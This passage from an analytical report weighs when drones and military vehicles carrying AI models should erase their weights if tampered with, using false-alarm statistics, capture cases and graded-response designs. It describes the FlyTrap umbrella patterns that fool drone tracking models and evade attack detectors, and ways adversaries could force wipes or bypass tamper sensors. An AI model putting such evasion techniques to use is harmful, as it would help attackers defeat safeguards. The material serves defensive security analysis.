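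PUF enclosures have a similar problem. Garb and colleagues examined measurements taken between −20°C and 60°C and found that temperature shifted individual values by up to 1,500 units from their 20°C readings, whereas typical random noise was about 129 units. The device has to correct these shifts to generate the right key on a hot day. But if it corrects too much, it will also correct the damage from a drill hole and generate the key for the captor.

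They dealt with this by adapting a type of code that keeps a message secret from an eavesdropper whose copy is noisier than the intended receiver's. In their simulation, the device could correct normal errors, while an attacker who had drilled into the enclosure still faced about 100 bits of uncertainty, far too much to guess. The conflict may therefore be resolvable, but the evidence so far is a simulation based on measured enclosures rather than years of use in the field.

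Designers can also require several suspicious readings before the device erases anything. Staat and colleagues averaged ten readings at a time. Collecting ten new readings would take about 2.5 seconds with the laboratory equipment and 7 seconds with the cheap chips. Using several readings works well against random noise, but not against a fan or a hot afternoon, which shifts every reading in the same direction. Page's cumulative sum could make these false alarms more likely, because it would add up a small but lasting shift until the total triggered the alarm.

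Another option is to update the reference gradually as the device ages, but Staat and colleagues warn that this could give new ways in to attackers, who have already bypassed the tamper sensors in some commercial products.

### Cold, vibration, shock and flat batteries

A tamper sensor in a vehicle is exposed to much rougher conditions than one in a server room. Staat and colleagues did not test their system in severe cold, under vibration or after mechanical shocks, and they say designers must account for such conditions when setting the threshold.

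Cold can trigger erasure directly. Garb and colleagues cite a commercial security module, the HP Atalla Ax160, that registers tampering below −20°C or above 100°C. Air at an altitude of 6,000 metres is typically about −24°C. A drone carrying a module with the same limits would need to keep it warm, or the module could erase its keys on an ordinary flight.

Vibration can shift cables, flex a mesh or loosen a connector. Averaging the readings removes much of the effect of a steady tremor, but a permanently displaced cable changes every later reading. Designers can make a device tolerate some movement. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* states that movement and vibration do not activate tamper detection in its nShield hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that stores keys and encrypts data with them. However, equipment in a rack vibrates much less than a tracked vehicle or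 a missile in flight.

Shock is harder to interpret because it can be real evidence of capture. A drone that crashes in enemy territory may well be in enemy hands within the hour, so the impact is a relevant reason to wipe its key. The same jolt in a truck probably comes from a pothole. Designers therefore need to check how often each vehicle gets such jolts when capture isn't imminent before they use one vehicle's shock threshold in another.

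A device that keeps its key in volatile memory loses the key if its battery fails. Entrust guarantees that the batteries in some of its modules can run tamper detection for at least three years while the modules are unpowered. A weapon stored for ten years would need several battery changes, and each could erase the key by mistake. Cold also weakens batteries, which could add to the risk for a vehicle left outside in winter. The owner could avoid much of this risk by storing the weapon without a key and loading one shortly before use, if there is time and a safe way to deliver it.

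### Payment terminals that erase themselves by accident

The best evidence of accidental erasure comes from shop card readers, which contain payment keys and tamper sensors. Stripe's *What happens if my Terminal card reader is tampered with?* lists shaking, dropping and exposure to liquids as causes of a tamper alarm, alongside attempts at unauthorized access. The reader then locks itself permanently and the shop has to replace it. In another version of its guidance, Stripe says the reader's payment keys are erased automatically.

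Other companies describe the same problem. In *Tampered Device Message*, a help page for terminals that display "ALL KEYS WERE CLEARED", the payment company Viva.com asks the shop whether someone spilled water on the terminal or dropped it, or whether the power failed while it was charging. EFTPOS Central's *What Does It Mean When an EFTPOS Terminal Has “Tampered”?* (2026) says the message does not usually mean that someone tried to break in. It lists drops and impacts among the most common causes, and adds that a failed component can set off the alarm without any outside cause.

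None of these companies gives the number of accidental erasures or the hours of use, so nobody can calculate a rate from their pages. Even a good sensor would produce mostly false alarms, because very few people try to open a card reader.

Security modules in data centres can make the same kind of mistake. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* classifies voltage or temperature outside the permitted range as a hardware tamper event, along with interference with the cover or fans. A faulty power supply or a broken air conditioner could be mistaken for an attack. Well-documented accidents with these modules are harder to find, perhaps because owners have little reason to publicize them.

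A failure in Germany shows the harm that losing a key can do. Gutmann (2009), in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, reported that the country's electronic health card project lost its root key when the module holding it failed. Without the key, the project could not issue new certificates or cancel existing ones. Kelm (2009) replied on the same mailing list, in *Re*, that the operators said they were still testing the system and that only a few hundred test cards were affected. Neither Gutmann nor Kelm attributed the failure to tamper detection, so it is not a proven false alarm.

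An accidental erasure does much less harm when the erased data is backed up. Entrust's customers can restore their keys from stored data and a set of administrator cards, but a shop with a locked card reader has to wait for a replacement.

### False alarms in a fleet of 1,000 devices

A device that gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours would run for more than 11 years between false alarms on average. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a small rate of false alerts can cause real trouble in a cluster of thousands of AI chips.

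Suppose an army has 1,000 such devices in use around the clock for a month of 720 hours. Over those 720,000 device-hours, it should expect 7.2 false alarms. If the enemy captures two devices that month and the sensors detect 95 percent of captures in time, the army should also expect 1.9 wipes triggered by real captures. These make up about 21 percent of the 9.1 wipes expected in total.

Almost four out of five wipes destroy the use of a device that nobody was trying to capture, and only 21 percent respond to a real attempt. If the harm from losing the secrets (L) is 19 times the harm from losing the device's use (C), the threshold for wiping is 5 percent, so switching the system off would be a mistake. If L is only three times C, the threshold is 25 percent, and wiping is slightly worse than doing nothing.

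The next table gives the expected cost for the whole month. It includes a less sensitive setting that produces a tenth as many false alarms but detects only 60 percent of captures.

| Policy | Expected cost if L = 19C | Expected cost if L = 3C |
|---|---|---|
| Never wipe | 40C | 8C |
| Sensitive setting: 7.2 false alarms, 95% of captures detected | 11.1C | 9.5C |
| Less sensitive setting: 0.72 false alarms, 60% of captures detected | 17.9C | 5.1C |

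The army should choose the sensitive setting for the very damaging secrets and accept the false alarms. The less sensitive setting is best for the others, even though it misses 40 percent of captures. A manufacturer can't choose the right setting for its customers unless it knows how they value C and L.

Whether wiping is worthwhile also depends on how often the enemy captures devices. With the sensitive setting and L = 19C, it is worthwhile only if the fleet loses more than about 0.4 devices a month to capture, or roughly five a year. On a training ground at home, the same devices would produce just as many false alarms and almost no genuine ones, so the army would do better to switch off automatic erasure there.

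The 21 percent figure is an average over all alarms. A reading far above the threshold, such as one from a mesh with several broken tracks, is much more likely to be genuine than one that barely exceeds it. If L is 19 times C, designers would ideally set the sensor's threshold so that a reading that barely exceeds it has a 5 percent chance of being genuine. To do that, they would need to know how often each size of deviation occurs in normal use, which they can learn by running the sensors on real vehicles for a few months with the erasure disconnected.

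The expected number of false alarms also doesn't show when they happen. The army can probably replace seven devices that fail on different days in different places. But devices with the same design and threshold may all fail on the same freezing night. An average of 7.2 false alarms a month could mean none for most of the year and 80 in a single night, perhaps just before an operation that needs the devices.

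## What would erasing an onboard AI model protect, and what would it cost?

Erasing an onboard model can keep its weights from a captor. The captor still gets the hardware and perhaps the machine's recordings, and erasure protects much less if he has already copied the weights from another machine. If the model is erased because of a false alarm, restoring it might take technicians an hour in a hangar, or the erasure might crash a vehicle with people in it.

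### Equipment built to be lost

American engineers expect an enemy to capture some of their cipher machines, and rely on daily key changes to keep messages safe. In February 1969 the Pentagon's research office asked Howard Barlow, who ran communications security at the NSA, whether the loss of the Pueblo would speed up work on new equipment. According to the NSA, he replied that the loss did not require emergency changes to the machines.

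His point held for the EP-3E's keys 32 years later. The crew threw out about 95 percent of the keys and codebooks, and US authorities replaced all but one of the keys at risk within 15 hours. The aircraft's software had no such protection. One laptop held source code, the human-readable form of a program, which would let Chinese engineers adapt the tools as well as run them. The investigators believed China had copied that laptop's disks and then destroyed them.

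A captured machine can still do harm after the key is changed. General Carter told Congress in 1969 that an enemy could study captured designs to predict later American machines, and could use the engineering in its own.

### Are weights more like keys or like machines?

Weights are more like the machine's design, because they go on working for the captor after the owner has stopped using them.

Stolen weights are also cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that companies had spent $78 million to nearly $200 million training two of the largest language models of the time. To run such a model, a thief would need only its architecture, which he might work out from the weights, and computing power costing less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

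Those figures are for models that run in data centres, and a drone usually carries a much smaller one. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* notes that the most capable models will probably need outside computing power, over a link that an enemy can jam, while models small enough to run on the drone can do less. Losing an onboard model should therefore usually do less harm than losing a leading laboratory's best one. But small models are also easier to take. RAND counts the size of the largest models, which run to terabytes, as a partial protection against theft, and a captor who has the whole machine doesn't have to copy the model out over a network.

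The captor can use the weights in his own weapons or study them to find out what fools the model. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They designed umbrella patterns that make a camera drone misjudge its distance from the person it is following. When they tuned a pattern to a model whose weights they had, it worked in 53.6 percent of video frames, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of success. The same patterns worked in only 4.0 percent of frames on other models. Simpler patterns that looked like a standing person worked on other models in 13.1 percent of frames, so an attacker without the weights can still fool a drone, but much less often.

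If a captor studies the model, the owner can limit the harm by switching to a different one, much as it would replace a key. Replacing a model takes longer than replacing a key because someone has to train and test the new model. A new model trained on the same data may also share some of the old one's weaknesses.

| | Daily key | Cipher machine | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a captor can do | Read messages sent with that key | Copy the engineering and predict later designs | Run the model and search for ways to fool it |
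| What the owner can do | Issue a new key | Design a new machine | Train, test and install a different model |
| What stays exposed | Recorded messages from that day | The old design | The old model's abilities, and any weaknesses the new one shares |

### What erasure saves and what it misses

Erasing the encryption key protects the weights stored on disk, but the processor needs a readable copy in working memory while the model is running, so the device has to wipe both the key and that copy.

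Overwriting the memory takes longer than erasing a key, but it is still quick. If the weights fill eight gigabytes and the processor can write 50 gigabytes a second, overwriting them takes about a sixth of a second, and the processor has to keep working throughout. Cutting the power is simpler but less certain to erase the weights, because ordinary memory chips can hold data for some seconds afterwards, and for longer if someone chills them.

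So a gentle capture can be worse for the owner than a crash. A drone that hits the ground at speed will probably lose power, which erases the readable copy of the model from memory, while one caught in a net may still be running with that copy intact and very little damage for a shock sensor to register.

Stored data needs separate protection. A drone may carry video, maps, its planned route and flight logs, and wiping the model doesn't protect them if they are on an unencrypted card. Xie and colleagues point out that a captor could use the logs to identify the pilot. On a cheap drone with an ordinary recognition model, the most dangerous secret may well be the location of the launch site, which the enemy could shell the same day.

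Erasing the model does not protect the hardware, which hardly matters if the computer is a commercial product but matters a great deal if the secret is the aircraft's shape or skin. It also cannot stop an enemy from learning how the model behaves by watching it in use.

### What captors have recovered

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American stealth reconnaissance drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel, that looked largely intact. Iran said its forces had brought the aircraft down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later showed what it called a copy. There is no reliable public account of whether the aircraft or its operators erased anything, but wiping its memory could not have hidden the airframe, which accounted for much of the drone's value.

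The only reported erasure of a lost drone among the cases considered here followed a collision between a Russian fighter and an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. Two US officials told CNN that the operators had remotely wiped the drone's sensitive software as it descended, according to European Security & Defence. John Kirby, a White House security spokesman, said that this had made it impossible for Russia to learn anything of intelligence value from the remains, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023). General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters much the same, CBS News reported.

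This account is plausible, but all of it comes from the aircraft's owner, who had a motive to give it, and nobody outside Russia can check what was readable. The operators had a working link and could see that the aircraft was lost, so they had nothing to gain by waiting and no risk of acting on a false alarm. They could not have relied on the sea to protect the secrets. A Crimean news outlet, citing a source close to Russia's Defence Ministry, reported that the Russians had raised debris from a depth of 900 metres (about 2,950 feet), which is less than half the depth at which the EP-3E's squadron would have let its secret material sink.

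None of these accounts mentions an AI model. The clearest evidence about those comes from Russian weapons that Ukraine has recovered.

| Weapon | Date | What Ukrainian specialists reported |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | June 2025 | An Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module, and a 128-gigabyte drive that probably held images for navigation |
| Molniya attack drone | July 2026 | A Jetson Orin module with readable terrain images and object-recognition code |
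| S-71 Monochrome cruise missile | August 2026 | A Jetson Orin module, which may mean that the missile uses AI |

The V2U can search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence findings in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports on the missile.

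The Molniya case is the most informative. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and that of other Molniya drones that had struck the city. They concluded that an AI system had guided the drone entirely on its own. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that the module was unencrypted and the object-recognition code still readable. dev.ua adds that the memory held templates of the targets the software was meant to recognise, including propane tanks.

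These accounts mention code and templates but not weights. If the drone recognised objects with a trained model, the weights must have been aboard too, and unless they were encrypted, only physical damage would have kept investigators from recovering them. Even the templates are useful to a defender, who can now cover the propane tanks or put out decoys.

There is no sign that Russia tried to erase anything, so the case shows how little some armies currently do to protect their models, not that erasure fails. An attack drone that flies only once is also the easiest machine to protect. Its owner has no further use for the model after the drone hits something, so C is zero and erasing the model on impact does no harm even if it was unnecessary. If the designers encrypted the weights and kept the key only in volatile memory, the crash would usually erase the key by cutting the power.

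Successful erasures may be under-reported, because investigators who find a blank module have less to report and may not mention it. In this case, erasure would have been a loss for everyone except Russia, because the readable code helped to establish how the drone had come to attack a petrol station.

An owner can also avoid the problem by sending nothing secret. Iran has captured a US Navy underwater drone built by the American arms company Anduril, and the Navy said the vehicle was defective and unclassified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*. If that is true, L was small and there was little reason to erase anything.

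### One model on many machines

Armies generally give each machine its own key, or can do so, but they are likely to install the same model on every machine of a type. If an enemy captures one machine before its model is erased, that capture exposes the model used on all of them. RAND notes that guarding individual copies is pointless once a developer has published a model. A capture is slightly less damaging than publication because only the captor and its allies get the weights, but guarding the remaining copies from that captor is nearly as pointless.

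Suppose the enemy captures two machines a month, as in the earlier example of 1,000 devices, and each erases itself in time with probability s. The chance that the model is still secret after k captures is sᵏ.

| Captures | s = 60% | s = 95% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one month) | 36% | 90% | 98% |
| 12 (six months) | 0.2% | 54% | 89% |
| 24 (one year) | Almost zero | 29% | 79% |

If a tamper response works 95 times out of 100, the army will probably still lose the model to a captor within a year. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping the model secret through 24 captures, the army would need a tamper response that fails only about once in 230 captures. The real odds could be worse than those in the table, because the formula assumes that s stays the same. A captor can study the machines that erased themselves and may learn how to get around the sensors on the next one.

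Wiping a machine protects less if the captor already has the shared model. Suppose the harm from losing one machine's secrets is 18C for the shared model plus C for the data that only this machine holds. If no other copy is at risk, L is 19C and the threshold for wiping is 5 percent. If the captor already has the model, wiping protects only the data, so L falls to C and the threshold rises to 50 percent.

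Even before the first loss, a wipe is worth less than it seems, because another captured machine may expose the model anyway. Suppose the enemy will capture 23 other machines during the model's life, and each has a 95 percent chance of erasing itself. The chance that none of them exposes the model is only 31 percent, so a successful wipe on this machine saves 31 percent of 18C on average, plus the data. The threshold is then about 13 percent. This slightly understates the value of a wipe, since one that only delays the loss by six months still gives the army six months' use of a secret model.

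Once an army confirms that the enemy has a model, it should consider making the sensors that trigger erasure less sensitive, because false alarms would erase working copies to protect something the enemy already has. But this is hard to confirm, because a captor has good reason to keep quiet about a model he can read, and a drone that disappears behind enemy lines sends no report on whether it erased itself.

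Armies could give different units different models, so that a single capture exposes fewer machines. The results from *FlyTrap*, which compared models with different architectures, suggest that this would help against patterns tuned to one model, but slightly altered versions of a single model would probably share many more weaknesses. Armies don't seem to be moving toward variety in hardware. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia uses the Jetson Orin in several types of strike weapon. These weapons may run different models, but anyone who learns to extract data from one module will find it easier to extract data from the others.

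### Capture by umbrella

A tracking drone follows a person by drawing a box around them in each camera image and flying forward or backward to keep the box the same size. The umbrella patterns in *FlyTrap* make the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead. The drone responds as if the person were walking away, and moves closer. If the box is half as tall as it should be, a drone 12 metres away will approach to 6 metres. Some patterns contain smaller and smaller versions of the part that attracts the box, so the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

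Xie and colleagues tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones without access to their software, flying each one ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within nine metres, the range of a net gun, on six flights, and within six metres on three. The team also captured a drone with a net. Two lighter drones, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, normally follow at about two metres. The Neo came close enough to crash on six flights and the X1 on eight.

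Ten flights per drone is a small sample, and only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial models. The perfect capture rate for patterns tuned to a known model is weaker evidence than these flights, because it came from trials in which a person carried the drone by hand to imitate its response. Some of those trials also began with the drone already in net range.

The experiments also included programs designed to detect such attacks. One of them, PercepGuard, checks whether the box moves the way a pedestrian would. It flagged 60.7 percent of ordinary attacks, but only 2.8 percent after the researchers adapted the patterns to evade it. Another, VOGUES, also checks the person's pose. It flagged harmless umbrellas more often than adapted attacks, at 66.3 percent compared with 52.4 percent. If a designer connected it to the erasure circuit, false alarms would erase many models.

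No single experiment showed an umbrella that both evaded the detectors and drew in a commercial drone, because the adapted patterns were different from the one that fooled the commercial drones. But those drones evidently didn't detect the danger either. People might not do better, since only 5.9 percent of respondents in a survey of 200 Americans found the pattern suspicious.

In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro moved forward at five metres a second while descending at half that speed. At that pace it would cover 12 metres in about two seconds, so the first usable sign of capture may be the net itself, which would stop the rotors and jolt the drone much as a tree would.

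That is late, but it may still leave enough time, because a circuit can erase a key and overwrite the memory well before anyone can walk over and open the case. A drone with fast erasure therefore doesn't need to recognise the umbrella if it treats a sudden stop in hostile territory as strong evidence of capture. A second way of measuring distance, such as a forward rangefinder, might give earlier warning, because it would show the person getting closer while the camera software reported them moving away.

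Xie concluded more broadly, in the university's announcement of the results (UC Irvine, 2026), that the use of such drones in public, or in critical security and policing, should be reconsidered. Results from three consumer models are weak evidence for that, and military trackers may be harder to fool. DJI told Military.com (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*) that it had received the findings but would not comment on the uses described because it doesn't make its products for military purposes.

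### What a false wipe costs

The threshold C / (C + L) assumes that destroying the equipment doesn't hurt anyone. That is usually true of burning papers, but it may not be true of erasing the model that is steering a truck. Let H be the harm that the wipe itself does to people, whether or not a captor is coming. Wiping then costs C + H, while waiting still costs p × (C + L) on average, so the machine should wipe only if:

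p > (C + H) / (C + L)

If H is greater than L, the threshold is above 100 percent, so wiping at that moment isn't justified even if capture is certain. The following table uses invented values, with L = 19 throughout. C includes the machine itself if a false alarm would mean losing it.

| Situation | C | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at base with a backup | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| One drone in a large swarm | 0.2 | 0 | 1% |
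| In flight without a link, but able to fly home after a wipe | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| In flight without a link, and unable to fly home | 5 | 0 | 21% |
| Driving with people aboard | 1 | 100 | Never |
| The same vehicle after stopping somewhere safe | 1 | 0 | 5% |

At a base, technicians can reload the model and its key from a backup, so wiping them after a false alarm wastes little more than the technicians' time. That doesn't justify a wipe at every alarm, though, because nearly all alarms inside a guarded hangar come from mechanics and bad batteries. The chance that one is genuine may be even lower than half a percent, and someone can walk over and check the machine.

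A drone without a link can't get a new key or model until it comes home. If it needs them to get home, a wipe triggered by a false alarm over enemy territory may bring it down there, causing the capture the wipe was meant to guard against. The captor would not get the model, but would get the hardware and any recordings the wipe didn't cover.

In a swarm, the effect on the mission depends on how many drones wipe themselves at once. If a swarm of 50 needs 30 to search its area, it can lose 20 without much harm, but losing one more ends the mission. Separate accidental wipes will rarely reach that number, but a cold night that triggers many drones' sensors at once could do so within minutes. A drone that suddenly stops following the common plan may also get in its neighbours' way.

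With people aboard, the vehicle should stop before it erases anything. At 20 metres a second, with firm braking, that takes about four seconds and 40 metres. Few captors could open a sealed computer in a moving vehicle in that time, so the delay adds almost no risk to secrecy. Where the vehicle stops also matters, because a truck that wipes its driving model in the middle of an ambush leaves its passengers stranded under fire, and H is far from zero even without a crash.

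### Fallback mode

The danger of a wipe depends mostly on what the machine can still do afterwards. In the tracking drones that Xie and colleagues describe, a flight controller keeps the aircraft stable and carries out navigation commands, while separate software finds the target and plans the path. If a wipe removes only the target-finding model, the drone should still be able to hover. It could then land or follow a stored route home.

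A drone has to know where it is to follow a route. That is easy with satellite navigation, but an enemy can jam the signal, which is one reason to navigate by camera. Ukrainian intelligence thinks the V2U compares its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. If a wipe erased those pictures too, such a drone couldn't find its route under jamming, but if the wipe left them, a captor could see where the drone had been going. The designers have to choose, and whatever they leave for fallback mode should be something they can accept losing to a captor, like the cipher machines.

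An automatic wipe could repeat the EP-3E crew's mistake with the pilots' checklists if the designers encrypt everything with one key. If the model that recognises military targets had a different key from the software that steers, brakes and avoids people, the machine could erase its most sensitive secrets and still move safely. Separating them is harder if one large model does all of these jobs, which is a reason not to build the machine that way.

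On the ground, the usual fallback is to stop, which is reasonable for a slow vehicle in a field but dangerous in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. A walking robot that loses its balance model can fall on someone, and a robot arm has to keep holding its load. These machines need a simple controller that takes over at once and doesn't depend on the erased model.

On an armed machine, the fallback also has to stop the weapon from firing, because the erased model may have been what distinguished soldiers from farmers. A munition already diving at its target can only continue toward its last aim point or swerve away, and either could kill someone the model would have avoided. The designers could block the wipe during those last seconds and erase the key on impact. They should not rely on the explosion to destroy the computer, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia could still read the one they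 examined.

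## Should a person, a machine or a graded rule give the trigger?

For a machine that carries an AI model, a graded rule is usually the best choice. Under such a rule, the machine quickly takes steps that its owner can reverse, and a person decides on the permanent ones, or at least gets a chance to stop them. This is better mainly because an enemy can set off an automatic trigger on purpose, and a reversible step does much less harm when that happens.

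### A person on board

A person can use evidence that the designers didn't think to list. A sailor can recognize the ship's own technician opening the cabinet, and a pilot can tell that the aircraft is falling because something hit it. People can also change the order of the steps to suit the circumstances. At Lingshui, according to the U.S. Navy and NSA, the EP-3E's crew sent a last message over the secure radio before zeroizing its encryption device. That was the right order, although it resulted from an earlier oversight.

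But Bucher was misinformed, Osborn was busy flying, and gunfire wounded some of the Pueblo's crew. Fear of blame can also make a commander wait too long.

The EP-3E's senior evaluator took the axe to the laptops himself and then threw material out of the hatch, so he didn't know what was happening in the rest of the cabin. Neither he nor Osborn fully knew what secret material was aboard. Many of the crew never heard the order to start destruction and began because they saw others doing it. The investigators recommended naming people before each flight to lead the destruction and report on its progress, along with alternates. Whoever gives the trigger should also have no other urgent job, which rules out the pilot and probably the person using the axe.

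### An operator at the other end of a link

A remote operator isn't hurt or under fire, and may have reports from other units that the crew can't see. The operators of the MQ-9 that came down in the Black Sea were in about the best position possible to make this decision, because their link still worked.

But an enemy has most reason to jam the link just when the operator needs it, and jamming it before the capture will stop the erase command from arriving. Even a good link doesn't help much if the operator has to ask permission. The Pueblo's warning that the boats meant to open fire took 28 minutes to reach the Pentagon, while a drone that follows a patterned umbrella may have two seconds before a net catches it. A remote operator is therefore better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to restore a machine that has locked itself.

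### Automatic triggers and forced wipes

An automatic trigger works in a fraction of a second without a crew or a communications link. It is probably the only trigger that can work in time for a small drone caught in a net. But its sensors can't detect capture directly, only shock, pressure or voltage. The EP-3E's fall and loss of cabin pressure would have set off many tamper detectors while the crew still needed the radios.

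An adversary can also cause a forced wipe, which is a false alarm meant to disable the equipment. If loss of the link triggers erasure, he can do this with a jammer, without reaching the machine. Tests for accidental false alarms can't measure this risk, because the adversary chooses the moment and may be able to trigger many machines at once.

Suppose a jammer cuts off 40 drones for ten minutes, the enemy captures two of them, and the secrets are worth 19 times as much as the use of a drone (L = 19C).

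| Response to the jamming | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 × 20C = 40C |
| Erase the model on all 40 drones | 40 × C = 40C |
| Lock the model on all 40 until an operator restores it | 38 × 0.1C + 2 × C = 5.8C |

Erasing the models gains the army nothing and lets the enemy disable 38 drones that it did not capture. Locking the models loses far less value, if the lock keeps the captor out and the 38 surviving drones can stay safely in the air in fallback mode. The table uses an assumed loss of only a tenth of each surviving drone's value from the interruption.

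The technical literature recognises this problem but doesn't examine it in much depth. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, warn that self-erasing and self-destroying parts could enable denial-of-service attacks, which stop a system from working. They propose a precise contract, a formal rule that secure hardware checks before it allows an action, to define when a device should warn and when it should delete. This would prevent erasures that break the rule but not a forced wipe, because an adversary who fakes the evidence can trigger an erasure that follows the rule. Their separation of warning from deletion is more useful than the contract itself.

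Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives as one of 25 design goals for securing AI chips. They also suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat it by disabling a single part. This design makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier for an adversary to force a wipe, because they have to fool only one sensor.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder response, in which a chip without a valid licence shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets a new licence. By contrast, according to Staat and colleagues, a tamper-detecting system that detects an attack usually has to resort to "self-destruction", which includes wiping its keys.

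### How rocket ranges prevent both errors

Rocket engineers face a similar choice. A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket that has gone off course, for example by shutting down its engines or breaking it up with explosives. The rocket may come down on a town if the system fails to act, but a mistaken activation destroys a good rocket and its payload. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) gives common requirements for these systems at American test ranges.

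The system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 percent confidence. Engineers would need 2,995 successful terminations in a row to show this by testing alone. The Council instead accepts a system that follows its design rules and passes its component and pre-flight tests. An army could test a tamper response more directly, because technicians can erase a key and reload it thousands of times without destroying anything. Those tests would show that the erasure works, but not that the sensors recognise a capture.

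No single failure may stop the system from working. Designers normally meet this requirement with two chains of equipment that have separate power sources, cables and connectors and are mounted as far apart as possible. A single failure also must not set the system off in a way that creates unacceptable danger. If a single failure could end a flight without endangering anyone, the organisation flying the rocket must formally accept the risk to its mission.

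Arming is separate from firing. The receiver has to process a valid arm command before it will accept a terminate command, so one stray signal can't destroy the rocket. A mechanical barrier, or some other positive way of interrupting power, must also keep the explosives from going off too soon. The separation matters because nobody can stop a termination once it has begun.

Some vehicles also terminate their own flight if they lose power or the command link. The Range Commanders Council requires operators to keep this function off until about the time the vehicle starts to move. A timer then sets how long the link must be lost before the vehicle terminates its flight, and resets if the link returns. Designers can connect two receivers so that neither acts on a lost link while the other still has a good one, but this arrangement must never block a terminate command from the ground.

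For liquid-fuelled rockets, the safety official must be able to shut down the engines before destroying the vehicle. On a crewed rocket, the launch range delays destruction long enough for the crew to escape. A truck that stops before it erases its driving model follows the same principle.

The ranges also handle the problem of blame well. Their own safety staff control the termination consoles, and the rocket's owner may not activate the system without their approval. The people who decide to end a flight therefore don't lose their own mission. A navy could copy this by letting the agency that owns the secrets set the threshold for destruction, although that agency would probably give too little weight to the captain's mission.

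A newer type of system makes the decision on board, without a command from the ground. It can replace the ground command only if it is specifically approved for each mission, vehicle and range. It needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, normally with no gap longer than three seconds, and independent reviewers must check its software.

The comparison has limits, because nobody on a test range is trying to cause a false alarm. The range must also provide a radio signal at least 12 decibels, or about 16 times, stronger than the receiver needs, in nearly every direction around the rocket. If the link still fails, something is probably wrong with the rocket. Over a battlefield, a lost link may only mean that the enemy is jamming it.

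### Four steps from reversible to irreversible

A graded tamper response needs two copies of the key that decrypts the model. The working copy is in memory while the model runs. The stored copy is in a protected chip, which releases it only after an authorised person identifies himself.

| Step | What it takes to undo it | Evidence that should release it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the model and switch to fallback mode | A code from the crew or an operator | One suspicious sign, such as a lost link in a dangerous area |
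| Wipe the working key and the readable weights from memory | Reauthorisation, then a reload from the machine's own disk | Agreement between sensors, or a sudden stop in hostile territory |
| Erase the stored key | A new key, and perhaps a new copy of the model, from base | A breach of the protected chip, an operator's order, or no reauthorisation by a deadline |
| Destroy the hardware | A new machine | A human order, with nobody nearby, if the hardware itself is secret |

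The lock keeps a captor from using the machine, but it leaves readable weights in memory for anyone with the right equipment. Wiping the working key removes those weights, so the captor would have to break into the protected chip to recover them. Because that might take days, the owner can safely delay permanent erasure for hours or days after capture instead of seconds, and use the time to find out whether the machine has been captured or has just had an accident. If the chip is weaker than the owner thinks, there is much less time, so a breach of the chip should trigger immediate erasure of the stored key.

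The threshold formula shows how much the middle step helps. With L = 19C, a machine that can only erase itself permanently should do so at a 5 percent chance of capture. If wiping the working key costs 0.1C and protects all but 1C of the secrets, the threshold for that step is 0.1 / (0.1 + 18), or about half a percent. Erasing the stored key costs another 0.9C and protects the last 1C, so the threshold for that step is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47 percent. The machine can therefore wipe the working key, which is reversible, on very weak evidence and wait for roughly even odds before permanently erasing the stored key.

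The last step, destroying the chips, adds little if the secret is a set of weights that nobody can decrypt any more. Petrie and Aarne discuss destroying chips with a surge of voltage or a layer of reactive material, but mainly to stop someone from using a chip in breach of an agreement. Neither method suits a vehicle with people inside.

### Making sensors agree

Requiring agreement reduces false alarms and makes a forced wipe harder, but makes missed captures more likely. The next table uses invented numbers. Each sensor gives a false alarm on 1 percent of missions and misses 10 percent of captures, and the sensors fail independently.

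| Rule | False alarms per 1,000 missions | Captures missed | Sensors an adversary must fool to force a wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 20 | 1% | 1 |
| Both of two sensors | 0.1 | 19% | 2 |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.3 | 2.8% | 2 |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree is the best of these rules for a permanent step, while a single sensor is enough for the lock. The result depends heavily on the sensors being independent. If all three react to temperature, one cold night or one trick could set them all off. Sensors that detect a broken mesh, a sudden stop and an unexpected position make a better combination because these events have different harmless causes.

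### Arming, expiring keys and the crew's veto

An army can arm automatic erasure only for dangerous missions, much as the ranges wait for a rocket to move before arming. At a home base, the sensors would only alert a technician. The vehicle's position can help to arm the system but shouldn't trigger erasure by itself, because an adversary can fake satellite navigation signals. An adversary could also fake a position at home base to disarm the system, so disarming should require a code.

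Keys that expire protect a machine even if every sensor fails. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that let a chip do a set amount of work. Each licence carries its own number and the chip's identity, so nobody can use it twice or move it to another chip. The work could be counted in calculations, running time or clock time. This choice matters for a captured machine because a captor can switch it off and study it for months without using up a licence measured in calculations. A deadline for erasing the stored key therefore needs a clock that runs on its own battery.

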